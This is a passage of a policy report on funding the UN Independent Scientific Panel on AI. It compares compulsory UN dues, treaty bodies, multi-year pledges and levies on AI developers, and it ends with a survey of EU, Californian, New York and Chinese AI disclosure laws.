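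The UN's general defence, in the Panel's FAQ, is that members must disclose their interests and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Kahl added that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal from work on subjects where they have an interest. This is better than just filing the declarations, but outsiders can't tell who is recused from what. The screening could also have been more separate from the Panel's administration. Inquirer reported that the digital office, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union reviewed the candidates, and the same three bodies supply members of the secretariat.

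Tucker and colleagues noted that the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database, while the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps the forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues wanted the UN Panel to publish individual declarations and have a standing committee with recusal rules. Some members might dislike having their finances online, and a few good candidates might not apply. Still, publication seems worth these drawbacks for a body whose authority comes only from governments' trust in its members.

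There is good evidence that disclosures are missing but, so far, no public evidence that a donor changed anything the Panel wrote. The second finding is weak because the grant agreements and declarations that could contain such evidence are unpublished. The UN could publish the amounts and conditions now without another vote, since the Assembly has already called for contributions to be public. If the donations are harmless, as they may well be, publishing these details would also be the easiest way to show it.

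Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism by Tucker and colleagues, has itself received money from the Omidyar Network and discloses this under the article. In that case, at least, the funding did not stop the outlet from publishing criticism of its funder.

### Would pooled money solve the problem?

Tucker and colleagues thought disclosure was not enough. They proposed that governments pay into a common pool, or into a fund reserved for the Panel, instead of making earmarked national donations (gifts restricted to a purpose the donor chooses). They also wanted a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat, because the digital office has its own policy mandate. Part of that firewall already exists. The drafting staff take their instructions on content from the Panel, but the fundraisers and the coordinator still work for the digital office.

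Earmarking can shape an assessment even if the donor never sees a draft. If a government offers to pay for a brief on AI in schools, and nobody offers to pay for one on unreleased models, the Panel is more likely to write about schools. The brief could be entirely accurate, but the Panel's choice of topics would still reflect donors' interests. With pooled money, the members could choose a topic before allocating the funds. Nobody has shown that the current donations are earmarked, but outsiders can't rule it out while the conditions are unpublished.

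Pooling may lead some governments to give less if they can't show voters what their money bought. It also does little to reduce the influence that comes with a large share, because a country that supplies 85% of a pool can threaten to leave as effectively as one that pays for 85% of the projects. The country may not need to make the threat if the people raising next year's money already know what its government would object to.

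Pooling contributions also does not make the income last. The Panel members' terms run until February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, but the General Assembly's coming review could end the Panel's mandate sooner. A cautious donor might wait for that decision before promising money for 2028.

If a panel only reads published papers, uncertain funding means fewer meetings and a thinner report. Uncertain funding would matter more if the Panel ever held confidential developer data, because it would have to keep the data secure even in years when its income fell. A company could reasonably ask who would protect its files if a donor withdrew. The UN could offer more assurance if member states had to fund the Panel under the UN's formula for compulsory contributions.

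## How could governments be bound to pay?

The UN already charges its members compulsory dues. Under Article 17 of the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly approves the organisation's budget, and the members bear its expenses "as apportioned by the General Assembly". According to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), a state accepts this legal obligation when it joins. Members do not get to approve each item separately.

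Governments could fund the UN Panel through their UN dues. They could also found a separate treaty body that charges its own dues, or sign pledges that last several years. Any of these would bind them more tightly than donations do, but none would guarantee payment.

### Dues under the UN Charter

UN dues cover only "expenses of the Organization", and states have argued about what those words include. In the early 1960s France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping missions, including the one in the Congo, that they considered unlawful. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962, by nine votes to five, that the costs were expenses of the organisation. The costs of a scientific panel created by the General Assembly should be easier to classify that way than the costs of peacekeeping.

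Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, budgetary questions need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. If all 193 members voted, 129 could put the Panel in the budget even if the United States and China objected, and the outvoted states would still owe their shares. In practice the Assembly tries to settle its budget by consensus, so a minority that holds out has more bargaining power than the voting rule alone would give it.

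Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly if its arrears equal or exceed what it owed for the preceding two full years. The Assembly may make an exception for a member that could not pay for reasons beyond its control. Its Fifth Committee, which handles financial matters and includes every member state, considers requests for this exception.

The UN's penalty for unpaid dues, losing the vote in the General Assembly, failed its first big test. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed enough to lose its vote, but the Assembly avoided a confrontation by going almost a whole session without formal votes.

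### From a resolution to a budget line

In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel within existing resources, so it would first have to replace that instruction with a request for new money. Under rule 153 of its rules of procedure, the Assembly can't vote on a resolution that costs money until the Fifth Committee has had a chance to report the effect on the budget. The Secretary-General provides the cost estimate.

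The Secretary-General would then include the cost of the Panel's staff, travel and meetings in the proposed budget for the following year. Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026) describes the next steps. An advisory committee of 21 budget experts recommends changes, and member states bargain over the proposal in the Fifth Committee. The full Assembly adopts the result, usually in late December, and the UN bills each member. Members have 30 days to pay, but only 55 met that deadline in 2026, according to the United Nations.

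A new activity can lose its funding at any of these stages. In December 2024, three months after states agreed to the Global Digital Compact, the Fifth Committee discussed how to pay for it, including the future Panel. The advisory committee recommended adding the necessary staff in phases and wanted clearer functions for the UN's digital office. According to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count*, the office secured only a handful of posts and still relied heavily on voluntary contributions.

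The budget has shrunk since then. Guterres proposed $3.238 billion for 2026, 15.1% less than the year before (Global Issues, *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget*, 2025), and the Assembly settled on $3.45 billion. In written testimony to the US Congress, Yeo (2026) called the resulting $270 million cut the largest ever. The proposal for 2027 would cut another $40.8 million (Global Issues, *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says*, 2026). A new $20 million line would be only about 0.6% of the budget, but it would use up about half of that saving.

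The obvious time to try is the session that opens in September 2027, when the Assembly may reconsider the Panel's mandate anyway. It is also due to adopt the budget for 2028 and a new formula for sharing costs, because the present one expires at the end of 2027. Supporters could argue for the mandate and the money together, but opponents could demand concessions on one in return for agreeing to the other.

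### What $20 million would cost each state

Suppose the Panel needed $20 million a year. That is probably a generous estimate, since the UN-backed scientific panels on climate and biodiversity each have a central budget closer to $10 million and rely on unpaid authors.

The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) lists each member's percentage for 2025 to 2027. The calculation starts from a country's share of world income, averaged over three and six years, with an allowance for debt. A country with below-average income per head then gets a discount equal to 80% of the percentage by which it falls short of the average. For example, a country at half the average gets a 40% discount. Richer countries make up the difference. No country pays less than 0.001% or more than 22%, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%.

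| State | UN rate for 2025–2027 | Share of $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | $4,400,000 |
| China | 20.004% | $4,000,800 |
| Japan | 6.930% | $1,386,000 |
| Brazil (middle income) | 1.411% | $282,200 |
| Kenya | 0.037% | $7,400 |
| Tuvalu (at the floor) | 0.001% | $200 |

The 28 states at the minimum rate would pay $5,600 in total. The five largest payers (the United States, China, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom) would supply almost 59% of the money but have only five of the 193 votes. Large payers therefore have good reason to insist on consensus. Even so, the UN General Assembly adopted this scale by 157 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions, and the five states that voted against it still have to pay under it.

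None of these states would get a separate bill for the Panel, because its cost would be part of their dues to the whole UN. A government that disliked the Panel could not lawfully cancel its own share. In January 2026, for example, President Trump told American agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organisations, including the UN Conference on Trade and Development, which gets much of its money from the regular budget. The United States still owes 22% of that money, even if its officials stop taking part.

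### Late payers and non-payers

Governments that are bound to pay can still pay late or only in part, as UN dues show. The United States made only small payments towards its dues in 2025 and early 2026, according to Human Rights Watch. China paid in full but very late, on 27 December in 2024 and 29 October in 2025. At the end of April 2026, the United States owed the UN's regular budget $2.04 billion and China owed $429 million. Catherine Pollard, the UN's head of management, expected the UN to collect only 91.1% of the year's dues.

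The shortage affects some UN activities much more than others. If it fell evenly, a Panel with a $20 million budget would receive $18.2 million and could manage. But an inquiry into abuses in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, which the UN's Human Rights Council set up in February 2025, did not hire its first team members until June 2026. Many other UN investigations have only 40% to 60% of their budgeted staff. The Panel has to report every year, so if it waited 16 months for staff, at least one report would be poor or missing.

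An accounting rule made matters worse by requiring the UN to credit unspent money to its members at the end of each budget period, even if the money was unspent because it had never arrived. A body could lose its staff because a state hadn't paid, and the UN would then have to "return" the unused salaries. In June 2026 the Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial. The UN's controller said in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) that without the change, the UN would have had to return $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027. The controller added that the only real fix was for members to pay in full.

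Article 19 seems to have some force. The United States announced a $725 million payment in August 2026. In KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*, experts warned that the United States would need to pay more to keep its vote in January. After the money arrived in September, a UN spokesman said the country no longer risked losing its vote in 2027, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). It still owed the regular budget $1.31 billion.

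A country can therefore owe almost two years of dues indefinitely and still keep its vote. Other members resent this. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 bloc of developing countries, complained to the Fifth Committee about one state that could pay but did not, the United Nations reported. In October an Indian delegate said one member owed over 90% of the regular budget arrears, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026).

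Human Rights Watch wants tougher penalties. It pointed to the International Labour Organization, a UN agency that cancelled a senior American official's appointment as deputy head because US payments were late. The UN Panel could hardly do the same, because its members serve as individuals, and excluding American scientists because their government is behind on its dues would mostly damage the reports.

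A reserve would help more, at least against late payment. If the United States and China both paid on the last day of the year, a body with a $20 million annual budget would need $8.4 million to cover the gap, or about five months' spending. The Panel would need to keep this money in an account that the rest of the UN could not use. By October 2025, the UN had borrowed all of the Working Capital Fund, its general reserve for late dues. No affordable reserve would cover a large member that stopped paying permanently. An $8.4 million reserve would replace the American share for less than two years.

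### A treaty body with its own dues

Governments could avoid the UN's cash problems by founding a separate organisation. The closest model is the preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. It runs a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions, on a budget of roughly $130 million a year. The treaty's signatories pay under the UN scale, adjusted because some UN members have not signed. A signatory that has not paid in full within a year of the request loses its vote in the commission, a stricter rule than the UN's.

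The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have either never ratified it or withdrawn their ratification. In 1996 the signatories created a preparatory commission and agreed to fund it at once, so that work could begin before the treaty took effect. Supporters of an AI assessment body could do the same and start work before every parliament had voted.

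Each state that stays out of such a body raises the bill for the others. Without the United States, the remaining UN rates add up to 78%, so each member's rate in an AI body would be its UN rate divided by 0.78. On a $20 million budget, China's share would rise from $4.0 million to $5.1 million, and Brazil's from $282,200 to about $361,800. If China stayed out too, the remaining rates would add up to just under 58%, and Brazil would owe about $486,600. A ceiling on any one country's share, like the UN's 22%, would change these figures somewhat.

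Governments could easily afford these sums. The Convention on Biological Diversity (2025) also uses the UN scale to divide its core budget, even though the United States has never joined it. An AI body without the United States and China would find access to developers a harder problem than funding, because almost all the leading developers would be in countries that had not agreed to cooperate with it.

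A treaty does not stop a large member from choosing what to pay for. In 2001 the Bush administration stopped paying for the nuclear test-ban commission's work on on-site inspections but continued to support its monitoring stations. This is a worrying precedent for an AI body, which might also want to do more intrusive work than collecting public evidence.

Treaty bodies are also easier to leave than the UN, whose Charter has no withdrawal clause. The World Health Organization (WHO) has its own constitution and dues, and the United States left it in January 2026. Under a planned increase in dues, the United States would have owed $155.6 million for that year had it stayed, according to Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*. No other member would have owed as much.

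Given these weaknesses, dues alone hardly justify negotiating a treaty. The better reason is that a treaty could also cover access to developer data, which a UN budget vote cannot.

### Pledges that last several years

A few willing governments could make binding promises to provide money for five or ten years. A host country could do this, for example, in its host agreement, the legal agreement between an international organisation and the country where it is based. Host agreements normally cover offices, taxes and legal immunities, but they can also include a promise of annual payments. This might suit the Safety Report, which Britain now supports through short contracts and its own civil servants.

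Governments' long-term pledges can be firm enough to borrow against. Since 2006 the International Finance Facility for Immunisation has sold bonds to pay for vaccines in poor countries. It repays investors from grants that governments are legally bound to pay, some for 20 years or more. Investors would have charged more interest if they had expected ministers to cancel the grants after an election.

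A funding promise in national law is often weaker than it looks, because the parliament that passed it can change it. Sometimes a government can pay less without changing the law. A British law of 2015 set foreign aid at 0.7% of national income, but the government cut aid to 0.5% in 2021 with the law still in place. The law's only sanction was that a minister had to explain the shortfall to Parliament. The Congressional Research Service noted that the US Congress has taken back money it had already approved for UN-related accounts.

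A signed agreement with the assessment body would be better, provided it specified the amounts, the dates and who settles disputes. Staggering the starting dates would also help. If five governments each promised $4 million a year for five years but began in different years, only one pledge would expire at a time, so the body would never have to renegotiate more than a fifth of its income in one year.

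### How the climate and biodiversity panels manage

The member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, approve each body's budget in a plenary but are not obliged to contribute to it. The money comes from trust funds that rely on voluntary contributions, and UN agencies and host countries provide some staff and office space.

The United States had been giving the IPCC about $2 million a year when the first Trump administration stopped paying in 2017. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, promised that Europe would cover the gap, and the panel completed its sixth assessment in 2023. By contrast, a budget shortfall in 2017 led IPBES members to postpone three assessments, on invasive species, the use of wild species and how people value nature. The last appeared in 2023.

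Both panels were on President Trump's January 2026 list of 66 organisations to leave. The United States had never owed them anything, so they had no debt to claim when it left. A compulsory contribution would at least have given them a claim on a later administration. Such claims can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, as the September payment to the UN shows.

Still, the IPCC has relied on donations for more than 35 years and has become the standard authority on its subject, so compulsory funding can't be essential to good science. But the IPCC has time to make up for one bad year of fundraising, and the UN Panel, which reports annually, doesn't. Oweke put the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years and that of IPBES at about three.

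IPBES also accepts only unconditional contributions to its general trust fund, and donors may not use them to steer its work. The UN Panel could adopt the same rule now, before anyone agrees on compulsory funding.

### Would a budget vote influence the reports?

Compulsory funding would free the Panel from dependence on its donors but give 193 governments a yearly vote on its money. They could punish the Panel for a report by cutting its budget, even if they left the report unchanged. In 2026 the Panel published its brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident on 21 September, and Guterres presented the next UN budget to the Fifth Committee about three weeks later, on 13 October. A government embarrassed by such a brief could have used that budget debate to propose fewer staff for the Panel.

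Governments already use funding to limit human rights work at the UN. According to Human Rights Watch, China, Russia and other countries have long used budget negotiations to cut human rights posts and defund investigations. The 21 experts on the UN's budget advisory committee are supposed to be independent, but diplomats said the Chinese and Russian members essentially follow their governments. The United States, Israel and a handful of European governments have also supported efforts to defund a UN inquiry into abuses in Israel and Palestine.

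But the attempt to defund that inquiry failed. A state needs many allies to remove an activity from the UN budget, whereas a donor can stop giving alone. On this evidence, compulsory funding would protect the Panel fairly well against one angry government, even a powerful one, but less well against a large bloc. A report that criticised how dozens of governments use AI on their own citizens would therefore be more dangerous for the Panel than a brief about a single American or Chinese company, which would probably annoy one government.

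Governments can limit the danger by separating decisions about money from decisions about the text. An early plan for the Panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), would have combined them in a council of 40 states. The council would have approved the experts and the annual report and had a say in the budget. It could also have rewritten the experts' wording with a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes.

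Morse and colleagues argued that governments are more likely to use a report if they have had some influence over it. This is plausible, and the IPCC has authority with governments partly because they approve its summaries line by line. But under this plan, scientists who refused an amendment would have had to ask the same 40 governments for next year's money. The negotiators gave no group of states power over the text, and a move to compulsory funding should not change that.

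The argument over whether governments should give the Panel administrative guidance would probably start again anyway. Oweke reported that the developing countries' bloc had wanted a modest channel for such guidance, and that richer countries fiercely opposed it. States that have to pay will rightly expect to know how the Panel spends their money. Auditors and the Fifth Committee can tell them without seeing a draft report.

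Longer budget periods would also help. If the Assembly approved three years of funding when it appointed each group of members, the members could publish most of their work when no budget vote was near. The UN's regular budget covers only one year, so the Assembly would have to make an exception, and a later Assembly could reverse it. A treaty body could write the longer period into its founding rules.

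### What each route secures

| Route | Who would owe money | If a large state refuses to pay | Earliest realistic start |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | All 193 members | It still owes the money, and loses its Assembly vote at two years' arrears | 2028 |
| Treaty body | The states that join | It still owes the money and may lose its vote in the body, but it can withdraw | Several years, or sooner with a preparatory commission |
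| Multi-year pledges | The governments that sign | It breaks an agreement, with whatever remedy the text provides | Within months |
| Voluntary trust fund | Nobody | The body has no claim | Now |

The regular budget binds the most states and is the hardest to leave, but it depends on an organisation that keeps running out of cash. Pledges from a few reliable governments would bring in money sooner and more dependably, but the Panel would still depend on a small group of mostly rich countries, and everyone else would see it that way.

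A mix of regular-budget money and voluntary pledges would probably serve the UN Panel best. The General Assembly could put about $5 million a year in the regular budget for the secretariat and the members' travel. The United States would owe $1.1 million of this and Brazil $70,550. The total would be less than 0.15% of the UN's spending. Multi-year pledges without earmarks could pay for the rest, including thematic briefs and a reserve.

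If the Panel ever stores confidential developer data, whoever runs the storage should have enough money to cover several years' costs in a separate account before any data arrives. The Panel should not pay for the storage from the UN's shared cash or from a gift that needs renewing each year.

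## Could AI developers pay without gaining influence?

Governments could also make AI developers pay for assessment through a levy, a compulsory payment set by a rule so that no company negotiates its own bill. The case for a levy is that developers create the risk, profit from the products that carry it and know more about it than anyone else. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) added the economic argument that companies may spend too little on understanding the risk even when they know more about it than others do. The industry could also easily afford a levy. If developers had a combined revenue of $100 billion, a body with a $20 million budget would cost them 0.02% of it.

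Critics worry that AI companies would be funding the body that assesses them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating could try another agency. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites the American energy company Enron, which paid its auditor millions before both firms collapsed. The Global Solutions Initiative warned that rich sponsors, particularly technology companies, could use their money to gain political influence at the UN.

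In both financial cases, the client chose its checker and could switch to another. A levy removes that choice, but companies can still bargain over the law that imposes it. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their medicines, an arrangement Kalkar and colleagues offered as a model. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the regulator negotiates its review deadlines with the industry before each renewal.

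### What flu vaccine makers pay

The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates a network of laboratories that share influenza viruses, which manufacturers need to develop vaccines. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's member states adopted in 2011, companies that make flu vaccines, tests or drugs and use the network pay WHO a total of $28 million a year. The Framework set this total at half the network's running costs, which were about $56.5 million in 2010.

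WHO sends out a questionnaire each year to identify which manufacturers should pay, then divides the total among them. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* describes the division only in general terms, as taking account of the manufacturers' "nature and capacities". According to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, payments depend on sales of seasonal flu vaccine. If payments were strictly proportional to sales, a company with a fifth of the sales would owe $5.6 million. IP-Watch's *At WHO, Pharma Suggests Payment Plan for Influenza Virus Use* (2012) reported that the industry helped shape the formula.

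Companies nearly always pay, but often late. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2023) reported that by June 2023 the organization had received 97% to 99% of the money due for each year from 2013 to 2021. But only 55% of the 2021 contribution and 52% of the 2022 contribution arrived in the year of the invoice. *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* (Rawlings, Kim and Huvos, 2026) reports that the companies had paid over $350 million by July 2026. This is a good record for a payment that *Balancing Innovation and Equity* describes as "not obligatory".

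The manufacturers have little control over the spending. Independent experts review the proposed projects every two years. Companies may comment on draft plans, but *Balancing Innovation and Equity* reports some frustration that WHO does not take enough notice, which suggests that their influence is limited.

WHO can bargain with manufacturers because they want the virus samples. Rawlings and colleagues wrote that WHO has also signed binding contracts with 17 vaccine makers that would give it about 11% of the world's pandemic flu vaccine as they produce it. The UN Panel has nothing comparable to offer AI developers, so a levy they could decline would probably raise much less.

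### What oil companies pay

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), which governments created by treaty, compensate people for damage from tanker spills. They have dealt with more than 150 incidents in over 45 years, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The main fund, the 1992 Fund, charges any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in one year.

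Each government reports the names of these companies and how much oil they received. The Fund's Assembly decides how much money to raise and divides that amount by the total tonnage to get a price per tonne. The Fund invoices the companies directly. In November 2025 the Assembly decided to raise £8 million for administration and smaller claims, according to the IOPC Funds (2025). Companies had received about 1.445 billion tonnes in 2024, so the price was £0.0055355 per tonne. A company just over the threshold owed about £830, and one that had received 10 million tonnes owed £55,355.

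Large spills have separate accounts, and each company's share depends on the oil it received in the year before the spill, so a company can't reduce its share by importing less afterwards. The Fund also collected for three large spills that year, which brought the total to £34.5 million, according to ISCO's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*. A company that had received 10 million tonnes in every relevant year would have owed about £236,000 altogether. The Fund returns any money left after it has settled all the claims. After the Nakhodka spill off Japan in 1997, it collected £78 million and gave back £38.3 million.

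The companies pay but do not govern. According to the IOPC Funds' *1992 Fund Financial Review 2024* (2026), an Assembly of all member states controls the finances and elects a 15-state committee, whose main job is to approve claims. National law makes the treaty enforceable against companies. In Britain, for example, the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995* makes importers and receivers of oil liable to pay.

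The weak point is government reporting, because the Fund can't easily bill companies that a government hasn't named. The Fund's director can now send invoices based on estimates, even for past years, according to the Comité Maritime International's *Highlights from the November 2024 sessions of the governing bodies*.

The 1992 Fund can operate without the United States and mainland China, which are not members, because it charges companies where the oil arrives. In 2024, India received 17.27% of the oil, Japan 9.95% and South Korea 9.83%, according to the IOPC Funds' *Contributing Oil Received in the Calendar Year 2024* (2026). An AI levy could similarly charge developers for sales to customers in participating countries. An American developer would then owe money in Japan or Brazil even if the US government rejected the levy.

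WHO's flu programme and the oil fund both show that an international body can collect money from companies year after year. They provide much less evidence about whether it can criticise those companies, since neither exists to publish judgements about them.

The Health Effects Institute, an American research body on air pollution, is a better test. The US government and the motor industry fund it jointly, and one committee oversees the research while another reviews it. In 2000 it published a reanalysis that broadly confirmed two studies that had linked fine particles to early death and that industry groups had attacked. This is only one case, but it shows that scientists with industry funding can publish findings the industry dislikes.

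### Revenue, compute or number of models?

Each developer's bill would depend heavily on what the fee is based on. Suppose three developers together had to raise $20 million. Developer A earns 60% of their combined revenue, B earns 38%, and C, which gives its models away, earns 2%. A and B each use 40% of the training compute, and C uses 20%. In one year, A releases two models, B releases three, and C releases five.

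| Base of the levy | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $12.0 million | $7.6 million | $0.4 million |
| Training compute | $8.0 million | $8.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Number of models released | $4.0 million | $6.0 million | $10.0 million |

Revenue is the easiest of these to check because auditors and tax authorities already examine it. But a company such as Google would have to separate its AI income from the rest, and that split could be disputed. A revenue levy would also nearly exempt a developer that gives away a dangerous model. A minimum fee for anyone who trains models above a certain size would make such a developer pay.

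Compute is a closer measure of what a model can do, but developers keep the figures private, so the collector would first need a right to see them. A developer could also cut its bill by training more efficiently, without making its models any safer. Charging by the number of releases seems the worst option, because it would reward a company for keeping its strongest models in-house, where outsiders can learn the least about them.

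Kalkar and colleagues suggested fees that reflect the expected work, based on factors such as the number of model families, how much they have changed and how complex the assessment is. That makes sense for organisations that test particular systems, because every test costs money. But the UN Panel's costs barely rise when a developer releases another model, so it would be better to base its fees on each developer's revenue from customers in participating countries, with a minimum fee.

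### Who should hold the money?

The General Assembly can't tax companies, so a levy would need a treaty or matching national laws. National treasuries could collect the money and pass it on, but a government could hold it back, as some do with their UN dues. Invoicing companies directly, as the oil fund does, avoids this problem, though national courts would still have to enforce payment.

Kalkar and colleagues proposed a funding model for independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Companies would pay into a compulsory pool run by a separate administrator, which would choose and pay the evaluator. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest, but could not pick its own. The evaluator's pay would not depend on a favourable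 result or rise with the number of failures found. The pool would also keep a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and the funders could not veto its use.

The payments have to be compulsory because a company that pays voluntarily can choose to stop, as one of their comparisons shows. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an independent board to hear appeals against its decisions on users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, and has added money since. It can't take the money back, but it can still decide whether to provide more.

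Rosenbacke and colleagues drafted terms for a different kind of body, with five to seven members who would judge AI companies' public answers about who can stop a dangerous system. Laboratories and investors would pay into a pooled account, and no contributor could supply more than 20% of the money. The body would need two years' funding before it published its first judgement. No company or fund being judged could have a seat, and funders could see a judgement early only if it was about them. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, an interest they disclosed.

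The proposal called the payment a levy, but only "participating" laboratories would pay it, so a company could avoid it by staying out. The proposal acknowledged that a contract would not bind unwilling companies and that lasting oversight would need legislation.

The UN Panel does not test products for clients, so it does not need rules on assigning evaluators. The pool and the separate administrator would suit it well. Under the rule on seats, it would have to replace its four members from large American technology companies, or at least keep them off work about their employers. The rule on seeing drafts early needs care, because a developer can correct factual errors. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish the company's response unchanged beside the judgement, which is better than private edits.

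A 20% cap requires at least five payers, and it shifts costs from the largest company to smaller ones. A second oil fund, which covers very large spills, once had a similar cap for countries. In 2006 Japan reported 31.64% of the oil, but its companies paid only 20% of the levy and companies elsewhere made up the difference. Small AI developers would reasonably object to subsidising the largest one, so governments should pay whatever the cap leaves uncovered.

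The advance funding should also be renewed every year. A body that spends $20 million a year would need $40 million to cover two years. If companies paid this only once, it would run out just after they had learned what the body was willing to publish. If each year's levy instead paid for the year after next, the body could keep working for two years even if every company stopped paying after a harsh report.

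### Should foundations pay instead?

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international body that would take no money from AI developers. It would watch for AI systems escaping human control, mostly by using public information. Foundations would be its main funders, at about $50 million over the first two to three years. Foundations can plan beyond the next election and, unlike governments, have no national interest in what the body finds.

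Foundation funding has drawbacks. Foundations answer to no electorate and can change their priorities quickly. Those that fund AI safety are mostly in the United States and, to a lesser extent, Britain, and they have their own views on which AI risks matter. Foundations elsewhere, such as those close to Gulf sovereign wealth or Chinese technology companies, could bring other interests. Developers could also route donations through intermediaries to make the money look independent.

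Bollinger and colleagues proposed limiting the share of an assessment body's funding that comes from any one funder or region, with some of the money coming from governments acting together. They would let the body accept computing power, model access and seconded staff from developers under explicit agreements. But they warned that a body that relies on a company's computers is badly placed to assess that company.

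Foundations could pay much sooner than a levy could, since no parliament has to act first. They would be a good source of start-up money for a new body but a weaker basis for permanent funding, because the body would have no claim on a foundation that lost interest. A foundation whose wealth is in AI shares also has a stake in the industry's success, even if no developer has ever donated to it.

### Which safeguards limit influence?

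| Safeguard | Does it limit influence? | What a developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory payment under a formula | Yes | Lobby to change or repeal the law |
| Pooled account without earmarks | Yes | Suggest topics in public, like anyone else |
| 20% cap on each payer | Yes, if payers act separately | Join other developers in a threat to stop paying |
| Two years' money in advance, renewed yearly | Yes, for two years | Wait, and fight the next levy |
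| No seats or private early drafts for payers | Yes | Hire the body's staff later |
| Published amounts, conditions and interests | No, it reveals influence | Carry on, if nobody objects |
| Annual audit | No, it reveals misuse of money | Influence the text without touching the accounts |

Publishing donations is still worthwhile because the other rules are hard to enforce without it. For example, nobody can check compliance with a 20% cap if the amounts are secret. But publication is the only safeguard on donations in the UN Panel's founding resolution, so the Panel should refuse all money from developers until a levy exists.

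None of these safeguards covers access to information. A developer could pay its full levy on time but, after a critical brief, refuse to share its files for the next one.

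## Which laws already make developers disclose, and who may see the results?

A developer that refuses to show its files to the UN Panel may still have to show them to a government. The European Union, California and China already require some disclosure, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. But regulators usually have to keep developers' secrets confidential, and none of these laws names the UN Panel as a recipient.

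| Law | What the developer discloses | To whom, and by when | Secrecy rule | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: documentation | Design, training data, compute and test results | The Commission's AI Office, by the deadline in its request | Article 78 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act: serious incidents | What happened and how to correct it | The AI Office, "without undue delay" | Article 78 | The same |
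| EU AI Act: model evaluations | Access to the model, up to the level of an employee | The Commission, by the deadline in its decision | Article 78, which also covers outside experts | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's emergency office, within 15 days | No access through public records requests | $1 million per violation |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same office, normally every three months | The same | The same |
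| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | A state office, within 72 hours | Modelled on California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China's generative AI measures | A security assessment and details of the algorithm | The Cyberspace Administration, around the public launch | Officials must protect commercial secrets | Suspension of the service |

### Europe's powers

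The EU AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it is based. The developer must keep technical documentation but only has to share it if the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, asks for it. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents without being asked.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now restrict a model's access to the European market and fine the developer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million.

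The Act sets no fixed deadline for reporting incidents with these models, but a code of practice signed by most of the leading developers does. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

When the European Commission evaluates a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for more than documents, including source code, model weights and everything else that the developer's own employees can use. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. A developer that refuses risks a fine. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators similar access, but it can withdraw that promise.

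The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it could count against METR and the few other groups that already have inside knowledge of these companies.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments adopted in July, added a power of inspection for AI systems that a developer has built on its own model, such as a chatbot. Officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. They can't enter an office in San Francisco, but they can order the company to hand over information.

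The same amendments postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. They did not change Article 78, which sets out who else may see confidential information.

### The American states

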